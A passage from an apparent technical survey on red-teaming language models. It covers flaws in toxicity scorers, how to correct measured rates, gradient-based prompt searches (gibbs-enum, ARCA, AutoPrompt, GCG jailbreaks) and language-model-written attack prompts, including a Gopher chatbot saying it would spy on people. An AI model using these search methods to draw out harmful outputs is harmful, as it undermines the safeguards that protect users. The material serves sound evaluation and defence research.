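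They recommended recording the date of every score and rescoring old completions before any comparison. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggested rescoring a control set of texts each time to reveal changes in the scorer. From January 2027 nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so a tester can run a new scorer on the same texts and see where the two differ. But the archive won't include Perspective scores for completions that models write next year, so those completions can't be compared directly with the 2020 figures for GPT-2.

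### Dialect and identity terms

In its own early tests, Jigsaw found one of Perspective's best-known biases, which was to score harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues review later studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content, African-American English and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Perspective also flagged counterspeech, in which someone argues against hate and may quote it. Academic classifiers have shown the same bias against African-American English.

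Perspective also missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups, especially when a reader needed background knowledge to recognise it. Scores also varied by language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97, and German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. Nobody outside Jigsaw can determine the cause, because the company didn't document who labelled its training data or how. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors with fewer known faults aren't necessarily better.

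These biases concentrate false alarms on completions about minorities, where some of the worst real failures also occur. A model that discusses gay people respectfully could score worse than one that avoids the subject, and training against those scores would encourage that avoidance. The scorer's errors are harder to notice if the developer has already used it to filter the training data, because abuse it can't recognise stays in the data and the scorer misses it again in the completions.

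### How a search exploits the scorer

A search for toxic completions also collects the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a search produces 100,000 completions, ten of them toxic, and the scorer wrongly flags one clean completion in 1,000. The search will return about 100 false failures and at most ten real ones. A search that learns from the scores makes this worse. When the scorer gives a harmless completion a high score, the search tries more prompts like the one that produced it, just as it would for a toxic completion.

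This is why Jones and colleagues scored single tokens instead of whole texts, although those scores also came from a classifier, Detoxify.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a small model to write novel prompts, using a classifier that scores whole replies. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. One prompt asks how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. The reply says politely that cats are not sentient and can't be friends with humans, which is silly but not abusive, and the classifier scored it 0.987. A reply claiming that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house scored 0.91. Most of the published replies are similar, though one that denies a Chinese cook any personal life could reasonably offend. The classifier was trained on ToxiGen's prejudiced statements. Such statements often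 deny that a group can do or feel something, so phrases such as "not capable of" may have raised the scores.

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke the same model. In 100 attempts, nobody got a reply that scored above 0.5, which the researchers took as a sign of the automated method's strength. Another explanation is that the people were looking for real abuse, while the search had learned to find the classifier's mistakes.

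The researchers checked for this problem when testing another model, Dolly 7B. The search classifier's scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other toxicity classifiers, but this is weak evidence because classifiers can share mistakes. They also had GPT-4 label a sample of the replies. The search classifier and GPT-4 both called 23.6% of the replies toxic, and the classifier alone flagged another 20.9%. GPT-4 confirmed only about 53% of the classifier's flags, even though its instructions counted anything that might make someone uncomfortable as toxic. The paper gives a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94, but those figures fit the replies labelled "not toxic".

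### Eight scorers on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of scorers, although they measured harmfulness in general, not toxicity. They first reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how each defined harm. Only five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the scorer's.

They then tested eight scorers from those papers on the same outputs. The prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and the target models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used two attacks. GCG adds a machine-optimised string to each request, and the other attack changes the model internally so that it stops refusing. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to GCG and counted 48 successes. The table shows how the scorers performed on those responses. Kappa measures agreement with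 the human labels beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Scorer | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Kappa | Successes found, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | .69 | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | .79 | 45 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | .65 | 27 | 6 |
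| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | .21 | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | .65 | 32 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | .76 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | .71 | 41 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | .81 | 39 | 8 |

The success rates run from 1.9% to 7.7%. Because successes are so rare, plain accuracy would hide most of the differences between scorers. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of responses, but a scorer that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%. OpenAI Moderation's kappa of .21 is a better measure of its performance, because kappa corrects for chance agreement.

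The choice of scorer even affected which model looked safer. The human labels show little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable and OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable. Only the difference found by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which read the response without the request, flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The difference between the attacks was larger and less sensitive to the choice of scorer, since every scorer rated the second attack far more successful than GCG.

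Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation flagged it as violent, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. Other disagreements come from the score cutoff. On the 1-to-5 scale, counting ratings of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6% and a kappa of .65. Counting only the maximum rating, as some papers do, lowered them to 1.3% and .31. The success rate from the judge with a 0-to-10 scale stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tested, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

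All the human labels came from one person, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round and fixed it before labelling. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this person couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. A kappa of .81 therefore means close agreement with one careful reader, and another reader might have ranked the scorers differently. The error rates also don't carry over to toxicity. A toxicity classifier that Wan and colleagues ran flagged three of the 1,040 responses and none of the 48 successes, because harmful instructions usually contain no toxic language. Someone testing for insults needs to compare scorers against human labels for insults.

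### From flagged completions to a true rate

Two numbers describe a scorer's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic completions that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean completions that it flags by mistake. A flagged completion is either toxic and correctly caught or clean and wrongly flagged, so on average:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

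Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show how scorer errors distort attack success rates. In a set of 10,000 completions with a true toxicity rate of 1%, a scorer with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.03 catches 90 of the 100 toxic completions and wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 clean ones. The observed rate is therefore 3.87%, and about three in four of the 387 flags are false.

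If a developer then cut the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the observed rate would fall only to 3.09%, and 97% of the flags would be false.

The errors can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the scorer is right about 80% of the outputs of each. But the observed rates are 46% and 60%, which implies a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. This can happen with real models. Earlier researchers found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for harm. Bias against a dialect has the same effect. If the FPR in the earlier example were 10% for completions in African-American English, the observed rate for those completions would be 10.8%, even though the true rate would still be 1%.

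Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01, which matches the true rate. But the result depends heavily on the FPR estimate. Suppose the tester estimated the FPR from 500 clean completions, of which the scorer flagged 15. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%. At the lower end the corrected rate is 2.3%, and at the upper end it is negative, so the data are consistent with anything from no toxic completions to more than twice the true number. A negative result usually means the true rate is too low for this scorer to measure, or the FPR estimate is wrong. The correction is also unreliable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because the scorer then hardly distinguishes toxic from clean text and the formula divides by almost zero.

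A less obvious mistake is to apply error rates measured on one kind of text to another. An FPR measured on ordinary completions is far too low an estimate for completions found by a search that has learned to exploit the scorer. It also underestimates how often a prompt will be wrongly counted as having at least one toxic completion, because each additional completion is another chance of a false alarm.

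For rare failures, having people read the flagged completions is better than subtracting an estimated number of false positives. In the example, they would confirm 90 of the 387 as toxic. Dividing 90 by the 10,000 completions and then by the TPR of 0.90 gives 1% again, without using the FPR.

### Validating a scorer on a labelled sample

The tester first turns the failure condition into a guideline for raters, which should cover difficult cases such as quoted insults, reclaimed slurs, fiction and polite prejudice. At least two people then label each text without seeing the scorer's result, and some of them should know the dialects and groups involved. The agreement between raters is a useful benchmark for the scorer. If two raters reach a kappa of only .60, a scorer that reaches .60 with either of them may be about as good as the task allows, and the tester should report the disputed cases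 separately.

The sample should come from the same target model, prompts and decoding settings as the real test. A purely random sample would contain few toxic completions, so it helps to sample flagged and unflagged completions separately and weight the results. With the 10,000 completions above, raters might label 200 of the 387 flagged ones and 600 of the 9,613 unflagged ones. They should find about 47 toxic completions in the flagged sample, which implies about 90 among all the flagged ones. In the unflagged sample they would probably find one or none. Finding none would give an estimated TPR of 100%, while finding one would imply about 16 missed completions and lower the estimate to about 85%. Labeling more completions that score just below the cutoff would help, since many of the misses are likely to be there. The tester can also measure the TPR on a separate set of known toxic completions,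 but only if they resemble those the target model writes.

The tester should next set the cutoff on one half of the labelled sample and measure the TPR and FPR on the other half, because a cutoff looks better than it is on the data used to choose it. Both rates should then be calculated separately for each target model, search method, language and dialect, and for completions that mention an identity. One reason is that *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* found that two widely used judges differed by up to 25% on particular attacks and up to 24% on particular models, across more than five million model outputs. The paper recommends using several judges and checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. For example, if 25 of 100 flagged completions are toxic, the 95% interval for the share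 of correct flags is 18% to 34%.

If the scorer guided the search, a second scorer that the search never used should score the results, and people should read a random sample of the completions both accept. The published result should include the scorer's version, the date, the cutoff, any judge instructions, and the two error rates with their intervals. The tester can keep the labelled sample as a control set and rerun the scorer on it before each new comparison. If the tester only wants to show that a failure exists, the scorer's error rates don't matter, because raters can read the most promising completions and confirm one.

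## Searching for prompts token by token with gradients

A search method is any procedure that proposes prompts to find failures. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers developed several methods that change a prompt one token at a time and use the target model's internal calculations to choose which changes to try. They tested these methods on models that are small and old by today's standards, but newer search methods still use many of the same steps.

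### Why the search is hard

Someone attacking an image classifier can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the classifier's error grows. Someone attacking a language model can't adjust a prompt this gradually, because any change to the text replaces whole tokens with others.

Successful prompts are also rare. The Ubuntu chat model that He and Glass tested has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and reads prompts of up to 15 words, so there are about 10⁶⁷ possible 15-word prompts. Very few of them may lead to a particular malicious reply, and the only way to check a prompt is to run the model on it.

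He and Glass tried every prompt on a toy task, in which a model reads the letters of one word and predicts the letters of the next. With 33 characters and six positions, there were about 1.3 billion possible prompts. They ran two versions of the model on all of them, and neither version produced any of 500 malicious strings under greedy decoding. A seventh position would have raised the number to 43 billion.

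### Treating words as continuous

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The model's calculations on these numbers are smooth, so software can compute a gradient, which measures how much the log-probability of a wanted completion would rise or fall if each number changed very slightly. An obvious method is to adjust the numbers for the prompt in many small steps until the model writes the wanted completion, and then look up the nearest real tokens.

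He and Glass tried this on the Ubuntu model. They adjusted the embeddings directly in one version and one-hot vectors in the other. A one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for the rest. During the search the entries could take any value between 0 and 1, but a penalty pushed each vector towards a single large entry. Afterwards they replaced each vector with the word that had the largest entry. The targets were their list of 1,000 malicious sentences and a list of 500 normal replies the model had written earlier. The table shows how many of these targets the model produced under greedy decoding.

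| What the search adjusted | Normal replies | Malicious sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 95% | 7.2% |
| One-hot vectors, with penalty | 63.4% | 1.7% |
| The same vectors, converted to real words | 0% | 0% |

Every successful prompt failed after the conversion, even though the penalty had already pushed the vectors for the normal replies very close to one-hot. The model reads a prompt word by word, updating an internal state after each word. The conversion changed each word's embedding only a little, but the differences accumulated in the internal state, and the model's reply was entirely different. One prompt that had produced "no support for you" produced "i think you can set" after conversion.

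*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more careful continuous method called GBDA. It adjusts a table that gives every token a probability at every position, rather than adjusting a single prompt. At each step, it draws a random sample from the table in which each position holds a blend of tokens, usually dominated by one. The model receives the weighted average of their embeddings, so gradients can pass back to the table. A temperature setting controls how close each blend is to a single token. At the end, GBDA draws real tokens from the table and tests them. It may need several draws because real prompts can fail even when the blends succeed.

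GBDA was very effective against text classifiers, cutting the accuracy of one news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5% by rewording the articles. It performed poorly in later tests on language models, probably largely because a search for a toxic completion may need the model to write a particular sentence, while any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier.

### How gibbs-enum works

After the failure of the continuous search, He and Glass designed an algorithm that always keeps real words in the prompt and uses the gradient only to decide which words to try. They called it gibbs-enum. For a given target sentence, it works as follows:

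1. Start with random words. If the failure condition requires a likely prompt, start with a sentence sampled from a language model instead.
2. At the first position, compute the gradient with respect to the word's one-hot vector. This gives every word in the vocabulary an estimate of how much it would improve the result in that position.
3. Put each of the 100 words with the best estimates into the position in turn, run the model, and compute the true result. Keep a new word whenever it beats the best prompt so far.
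4. Do the same at every other position, which completes one sweep.
5. Stop after 50 sweeps, or earlier if a whole sweep brings no improvement.

The whole search was run from ten starting points, and the best prompt was kept. For a 15-word prompt, one sweep takes 1,500 runs of the model plus 15 gradient calculations. Trying every word in every position would take 450,000 runs.

The quantity that the algorithm minimises is

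L(x) = −(1/m) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ R(x),

where x is the prompt, y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the target sentence, and R(x) is the average negative log-probability of the prompt under a separate language model. The weight λ is 1 if the prompt has to be likely and 0 otherwise. He and Glass also multiplied the term for any token that already met its threshold by a very small number. If four words of a five-word threat are already probable enough, making them more probable gains almost nothing, so the search concentrates on the fifth. In the same way, R(x) drops out once the prompt is likely enough.

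### Checking the searcher on reachable targets

If gibbs-enum finds no prompt for a malicious sentence, either no such prompt exists or the algorithm missed it. The list of normal replies helps to separate these explanations. The Ubuntu model wrote all 500 of them under greedy decoding in response to real prompts, so a prompt exists for each one and a perfect search algorithm would find it.

Gibbs-enum found prompts for 82.8% of the normal replies on the model with attention and 65% on the simpler model without it, while the continuous search found none. He and Glass gained little by trying more starting points and more words at each position, as the hit rate on the simpler model levelled off at around 60%.

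The Switchboard and OpenSubtitles models produced too few different replies under greedy decoding to fill a list, so He and Glass sampled replies in which every word was above the probability threshold. For at least 99.4% of these replies, gibbs-enum found a prompt that kept every word above the same threshold. This test is easier than one based on greedy decoding, because each word only has to be probable enough, not the model's first choice.

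The normal list may still overstate how well the searcher works, because it contains bland replies such as "i have no idea what that is", which many prompts might produce. The searcher would more easily miss a threat that only a handful of prompts can trigger. A better check would also include rare replies, for example by training a copy of the model to insult the user after a few secret prompts and then searching for those prompts.

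He and Glass also built a list of 500 random strings of common words, and gibbs-enum could not get the models to produce any of them. The search could not force these models to write arbitrary text, which makes its successes on the malicious list more meaningful.

### From AutoPrompt to ARCA

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same two steps, a quick ranking by gradient followed by exact tests of the best candidates, to find out what language models had learned in training. The researchers searched for a few extra words that, when added to a film review, would make a model fill in a blank with a word that revealed whether the review was positive. With these words, one model classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. The added words were gibberish, such as "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

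Jones and colleagues adapted this approach to look for failures, using an algorithm called autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent (ARCA). It maximises the weighted sum φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x), where φ scores how well the prompt x and the completion o fit the target behaviour. This sum has a useful gradient, unlike the greedy condition it replaces.

ARCA searches over the prompt and the completion together. It can put a toxic word into the completion straight away and then look for a prompt that leads to it. This helps when the behaviour is rare, because a method that changes only the prompt has to keep trying prompts until the model writes something toxic.

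Like gibbs-enum, ARCA changes one position at a time. Suppose it is choosing a new token v for position i of a completion with n tokens. The score of each candidate is

s(v) = φ(x, o₁ … v … oₙ) + λ log P(o₁ … v … oₙ | x).

Computing this exactly for every token would take about 50,000 runs of GPT-2 for a single update. But the log-probability splits into two parts:

log P(o₁ … v … oₙ | x) = log P(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log P(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v)

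The first part measures how likely the model is to write v after the text before it. One run of the model gives this probability for every token in the vocabulary, so ARCA computes the first part exactly. The second part measures how well the rest of the completion follows from v. Because v is now part of the model's input, computing this part exactly would take a separate run for each candidate.

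ARCA estimates the second part with gradients. Call it g(v), and include φ in it if φ is also too expensive to compute for every token. If e is a token's embedding, then near some other token u,

g(v) ≈ g(u) + (eᵥ − eᵤ) · ∇g(u).

Everything that doesn't involve v is the same for all candidates, so eᵥ · ∇g(u) is enough to rank them. The approximation gets worse as v gets further from u. AutoPrompt uses only the token currently in the position as u. ARCA picks k tokens at random and averages the results:

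estimate(v) = (1/k) Σ eᵥ · ∇g(uⱼ)

Jones and colleagues averaged over 32 random tokens, which they expected to reduce noise and better reflect the whole vocabulary. ARCA adds the exact part to the estimate, takes the 32 candidates with the highest totals, computes s(v) exactly for those and keeps the best. It then moves to the next position. It stops once it has found a failure or gone through all the positions 50 times.

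When ARCA updates a token of the prompt, the exact part disappears, because the model reads that token but doesn't generate it. The exact part makes a large difference when ARCA updates a token of the completion. AutoPrompt uses only the gradient, which shows how a token affects the tokens after it but not whether it fits the text before it. Nothing follows the last token of the completion, so the gradient of the log-probability is zero there and AutoPrompt has no basis for choosing that token.

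### One update on a toy vocabulary

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is" and the completion has two tokens, currently "quiet" followed by an insulting noun. ARCA is choosing a new first token from a vocabulary of six. To keep the arithmetic simple, λ is 1, all six tokens have the same toxicity score, and each embedding is a single number instead of a long list.

Suppose ARCA picks "such" and "utter" as its random tokens. The slope of the noun's log-probability is 2.7 at "such" and 0.3 at "utter". The average slope is 1.5, so each token's estimate is 1.5 times its embedding. These estimates are useful only for comparing tokens, since they leave out a constant.

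| Token | Embedding | Log-probability after the prompt (exact) | Estimate for the noun | Ranking score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0 | −1.20 | 0.0 | −1.20 | −7.42 |
| quiet | 1 | −0.80 | 1.5 | 0.70 | −7.71 |
| such | 2 | −2.32 | 3.0 | 0.68 | −6.93 |
| an | 3 | −1.90 | 4.5 | 2.60 | −3.51 |
| utter | 4 | −6.91 | 6.0 | −0.91 | −8.11 |
| total | 5 | −6.91 | 7.5 | 0.59 | −7.82 |

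If ARCA tests two candidates exactly, it runs the model on "an" and "quiet", gets −3.51 and −7.71, and selects "an". The last column shows that "an" is the best of the six candidates, although ARCA would compute only two of the totals.

Without the exact part, the two best candidates would be "total" and "utter". Both often precede the noun but rarely follow "My neighbour is", so they are worse than the word already there. AutoPrompt would use only the slope at the current token. If that slope were −0.1, its best candidates would be "very" and "quiet", and the total would improve only from −7.71 to −7.42.

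After ARCA's update, the completion has a probability of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%. Greedy decoding would still begin with "quiet", so the completion isn't a failure yet. ARCA would next look for changes to the words of the prompt that make "an" the most probable first token.

### Tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues first tested how well the search methods could find a prompt that produces a fixed completion. The completions were toxic online comments: 68 with one token, 332 with two and 592 with three. For each comment, they ran ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA five times from different random starts, with prompts of two to eight tokens. ARCA nearly always did best on both GPT-2 and GPT-J, and its lead was largest on the longer comments. GBDA succeeded in less than 1% of runs with three-token comments on GPT-2, and it rarely found any prompt on GPT-J.

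All three methods failed more often than they succeeded on three-token comments, but some of those comments may be impossible to produce under greedy decoding. Jones and colleagues therefore also reported a normalised success rate, which counts only the comments for which at least one run of any method found a prompt. For three-token comments on GPT-2, this was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. The completion was fixed in this test, so ARCA never used the exact part of its score, and its advantage over AutoPrompt came from averaging gradients over random tokens.

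Normalised success is a weaker check than the normal list. He and Glass knew their targets were reachable because the model had already written them. Normalised success includes only the targets that at least one search method reached, so a reachable comment that every method missed is left out, which raises every method's score. The 58% figure is useful for comparing ARCA with the other methods, but it overstates the share of reachable comments that a single run of ARCA finds, unless the three methods together found them all.

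The results were similar for a less offensive set of targets, the names of the 100 US senators. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%. When the prompt could contain only lower-case tokens, which excludes many meaningless lists of names, the figures fell to 55% and 30%. GBDA never exceeded 5%. ARCA was also fast, with successful searches for a three-token toxic comment averaging 11.5 seconds on a single graphics processor.

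The surprise-toxicity test was harder in a different way because the methods had to choose the completion as well as the prompt. Jones and colleagues asked for any harmless prompt with a toxic completion, using the limits of 0.01 and 0.5 on each token's toxicity, and started each method from 200 random points. ARCA reliably found examples on both models, at every combination of prompt and completion length they tested. AutoPrompt never found one; it had no information about which toxic words the model was likely to write. In a search for French or German prompts with English completions, ARCA found some examples and AutoPrompt again found none.

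### Do the prompts work on other models?

A tester who can't compute gradients on a large model can search on a small one and try the resulting prompts on the large one. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving a version of GPT-3 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with two-token toxic comments. GPT-3 wrote the same comment as GPT-2 for 4 of the prompts and began with the same token for 50. The researchers read the completions and judged 21 to be toxic.

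This shows that some failures transfer to another model, but not that harmless prompts often do. The fixed-completion test doesn't limit how toxic the prompt can be, and several of the randomly chosen GPT-2 prompts in the paper contain swear words or insults. A base model would probably continue many of those with something rude, however they were found. The study also had no control group, such as random three-token prompts with the same proportion of rude words, so we can't tell how much of the 21% comes from the search.

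*ToxSearch* (2025) reports a similar result for newer models. It evolves prompts without gradients, by replacing words with synonyms, inserting negations, or translating a prompt into another language and back. Several of the best prompts it found on Llama 3.1 8B also worked on other models, but less strongly.

### Gradient search on newer models

The best-known descendant of AutoPrompt is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). At each step, it uses gradients to propose replacements at every position, not just one, and keeps the one that helps most. Researchers mainly use GCG to get assistants to comply with harmful requests, so its results give only indirect evidence about toxic completions of harmless prompts.

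Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three safety-trained models. As judged by GPT-4o, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success would have raised the first two figures to 93.3% and 68.7%.

Tan and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because larger models are harder to optimise against. But the three models come from different developers and had different safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. Any of these differences could explain the result. The search was also fairly small, at 200 steps with 100 trial replacements each, so a longer one might have found more.

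Some evidence suggests that model size matters less than it seems. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) searched for the exact text given to a model, using the model's scores for possible next tokens. They recovered natural texts of up to 17 tokens, on models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters. The length of the text and the size of the vocabulary affected the difficulty more than the number of parameters did. Their task is easier in that a correct answer certainly exists and the scores contain far more information than a single target sentence. Still, their result suggests that safety training may account for more of GPT-OSS-20B's resistance than its size does.

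The success rate also depends on the search algorithm. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new algorithms that beat 33 published methods at getting models to write random strings of ten tokens. A low success rate for GCG may therefore be due as much to GCG's limits as to the target model's robustness.

It isn't clear that the gradient makes these methods work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared GCG with a version that picks replacement tokens at random, and found that the gradient brought only a limited benefit. The test involved hidden instructions for AI agents, not toxicity. If the same holds for toxic completions, most of the progress comes from running the model on each candidate and keeping the best one. He and Glass concluded that the gradient narrowed their search effectively, because trying more than 100 words per position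 added little, but they report no comparison with 100 words picked at random.

### Access, length and unnatural prompts

All the gradient methods need the target model's weights. Developers can use these methods on their own models, and anyone can use them on open models, but an outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot can't. Jones and colleagues list searching without gradients as an open problem. If random replacements work almost as well as gradient-guided ones, a tester may need only the probabilities of the target completion, though many commercial services don't provide those either.

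With ARCA, the tester must also fix the number of tokens in the prompt and the completion before searching, and repeat the search for each combination of lengths. A search over eight-token prompts won't find a failure that needs a nine-token prompt. The completions in the toxic-comment tests were at most three tokens long, which is enough for an insult, but a chatbot's reply may run to hundreds of tokens and become abusive only near the end. A short completion can also be misleading, because the model might have gone on to reject or soften what it had written.

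The prompts are usually gibberish, which is the most serious limit for a tester interested in ordinary users. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG on 17 open models to look for prompts that have the same effect as a given natural sentence. For a sentence about a boy called Tom playing in the grass, the search returned a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". Where they could check the training data, such prompts relied on rarer tokens than natural text does. A simple classifier could also distinguish them from natural prompts using the model's internal activity.

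A failure on an unnatural prompt shows what the model can write, but it may involve different internal processes from a failure on a normal question, and fixing one might not fix the other. Searching against a better target model seems to produce slightly more natural prompts. The prompts that ARCA found for GPT-J were more natural than those for GPT-2, with a log-perplexity 1.8 points lower on average when GPT-3 scored both sets, although the search did not reward naturalness.

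Jones and colleagues used a perplexity term and fixed opening words for their published examples, but many prompts still look like lists of loosely related words. The prompt-writing models that Li and colleagues trained have an advantage because they start from a pretrained language model, which already tends to produce fluent text.

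## Using a language model to write the test prompts

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test prompts for another on a large scale. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher had no assistant training and behaved like a chatbot only because each conversation began with a handwritten introduction. A second copy of Gopher wrote the test questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. The classifier read the question as well as the reply because Perspective and other scorers that ignored the conversation had performed poorly.

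### Four ways to generate questions

The simplest method, zero-shot generation, uses no examples. Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it write the first item. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

The other three methods learn from those results:

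- Few-shot generation puts five of the earlier questions into the list before Gopher writes the next one. The chance of picking a question is proportional to exp(r / 0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with an r of 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with an r of 0.1.
- Supervised training adjusts Gopher to imitate the questions that drew offensive replies. The researchers went through these questions only once, to preserve variety.
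- Reinforcement learning lets the model write a question, gives it a reward that depends on the chatbot's reply, and makes highly rewarded questions more probable. The reward was −log(1 − r), which is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. A penalty with weight α discouraged the model from moving far from the supervised version.

The table shows the success and variety of each method. Self-BLEU measures how much the short word sequences in a question overlap with those in other questions from the same method, so a higher score means less variety. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are unique.

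| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Unique sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

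With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had pushed the model towards these questions because the chatbot often gave an offensive answer when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, for example that it would spy on people. The 42.3% therefore consists of much the same failure repeated many times.

Inoffensive questions drew 84% of the offensive replies under zero-shot generation and 68% under few-shot generation. But an offensive few-shot question drew an offensive reply 35% of the time, against 5.6% for an inoffensive one, so a search that rewards only offensive replies will tend to write ruder questions. When Perez and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write the questions, favouring successful examples more strongly raised the share of offensive replies from 5.4% to 13.4%, while variety, measured by Self-BLEU, hardly changed.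 But the share of offensive questions rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. The success rate and variety can both look good while the search moves away from the prompts an ordinary user would type, so the tester still has to apply a prompt threshold.

Natural questions also make it easier to see why a model fails. The researchers grouped the failures by wording and found, for example, that the chatbot tended to go along with questions about doing something unethical. They traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times. Findings like these suggest specific repairs, which the odd strings from a gradient search rarely do.

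### Why reward alone leads to repetition

Reinforcement learning trains the prompt-writer to maximise the average reward, which is the sum of π(x)R(x) over all prompts x. Here π(x) is the probability that the prompt-writer produces x, and R(x) is the toxicity score for x. The sum is largest when the prompt-writer always produces the single highest-scoring prompt, even if another scores almost as high.

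The penalty for moving away from the original model changes the best solution. With a penalty weight of β, the ideal prompt-writer gives each prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β), where π_ref is the original model and R(x) is the reward. Suppose there are only three prompts, the original model writes them equally often, and β is 0.1. The table compares the ideal solutions with a prompt-writer that samples in proportion to the reward.

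| Prompt | Reward | Reward only | Reward and penalty | In proportion to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100% | 73% | 45% |
| B | 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 40% |
| C | 0.3 | 0% | 0.2% | 15% |

In theory the penalty keeps prompt B, but the prompt-writer learns only from the prompts it happens to generate. If it finds A first, training makes A more probable and B less so, and it may never generate B. Hong and colleagues add that neither the reward nor the penalty encourages the prompt-writer to try new prompts. A stronger penalty preserves variety, but it also keeps the prompt-writer close to a model that was poor at provoking toxic completions. They tried several penalty weights, and none gave both high success and high variety.

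The problem is worse when the target rarely produces toxic text. Goethals and colleagues saw no toxic completion from most of their prompts even in 100 samples, so a prompt-writer may get almost no useful signal until its first success, and is then rewarded for repeating that prompt.

### Rewards for novelty

The method that Hong and colleagues call curiosity-driven red-teaming pays the prompt-writer for prompts unlike its earlier ones. It maximises the average of

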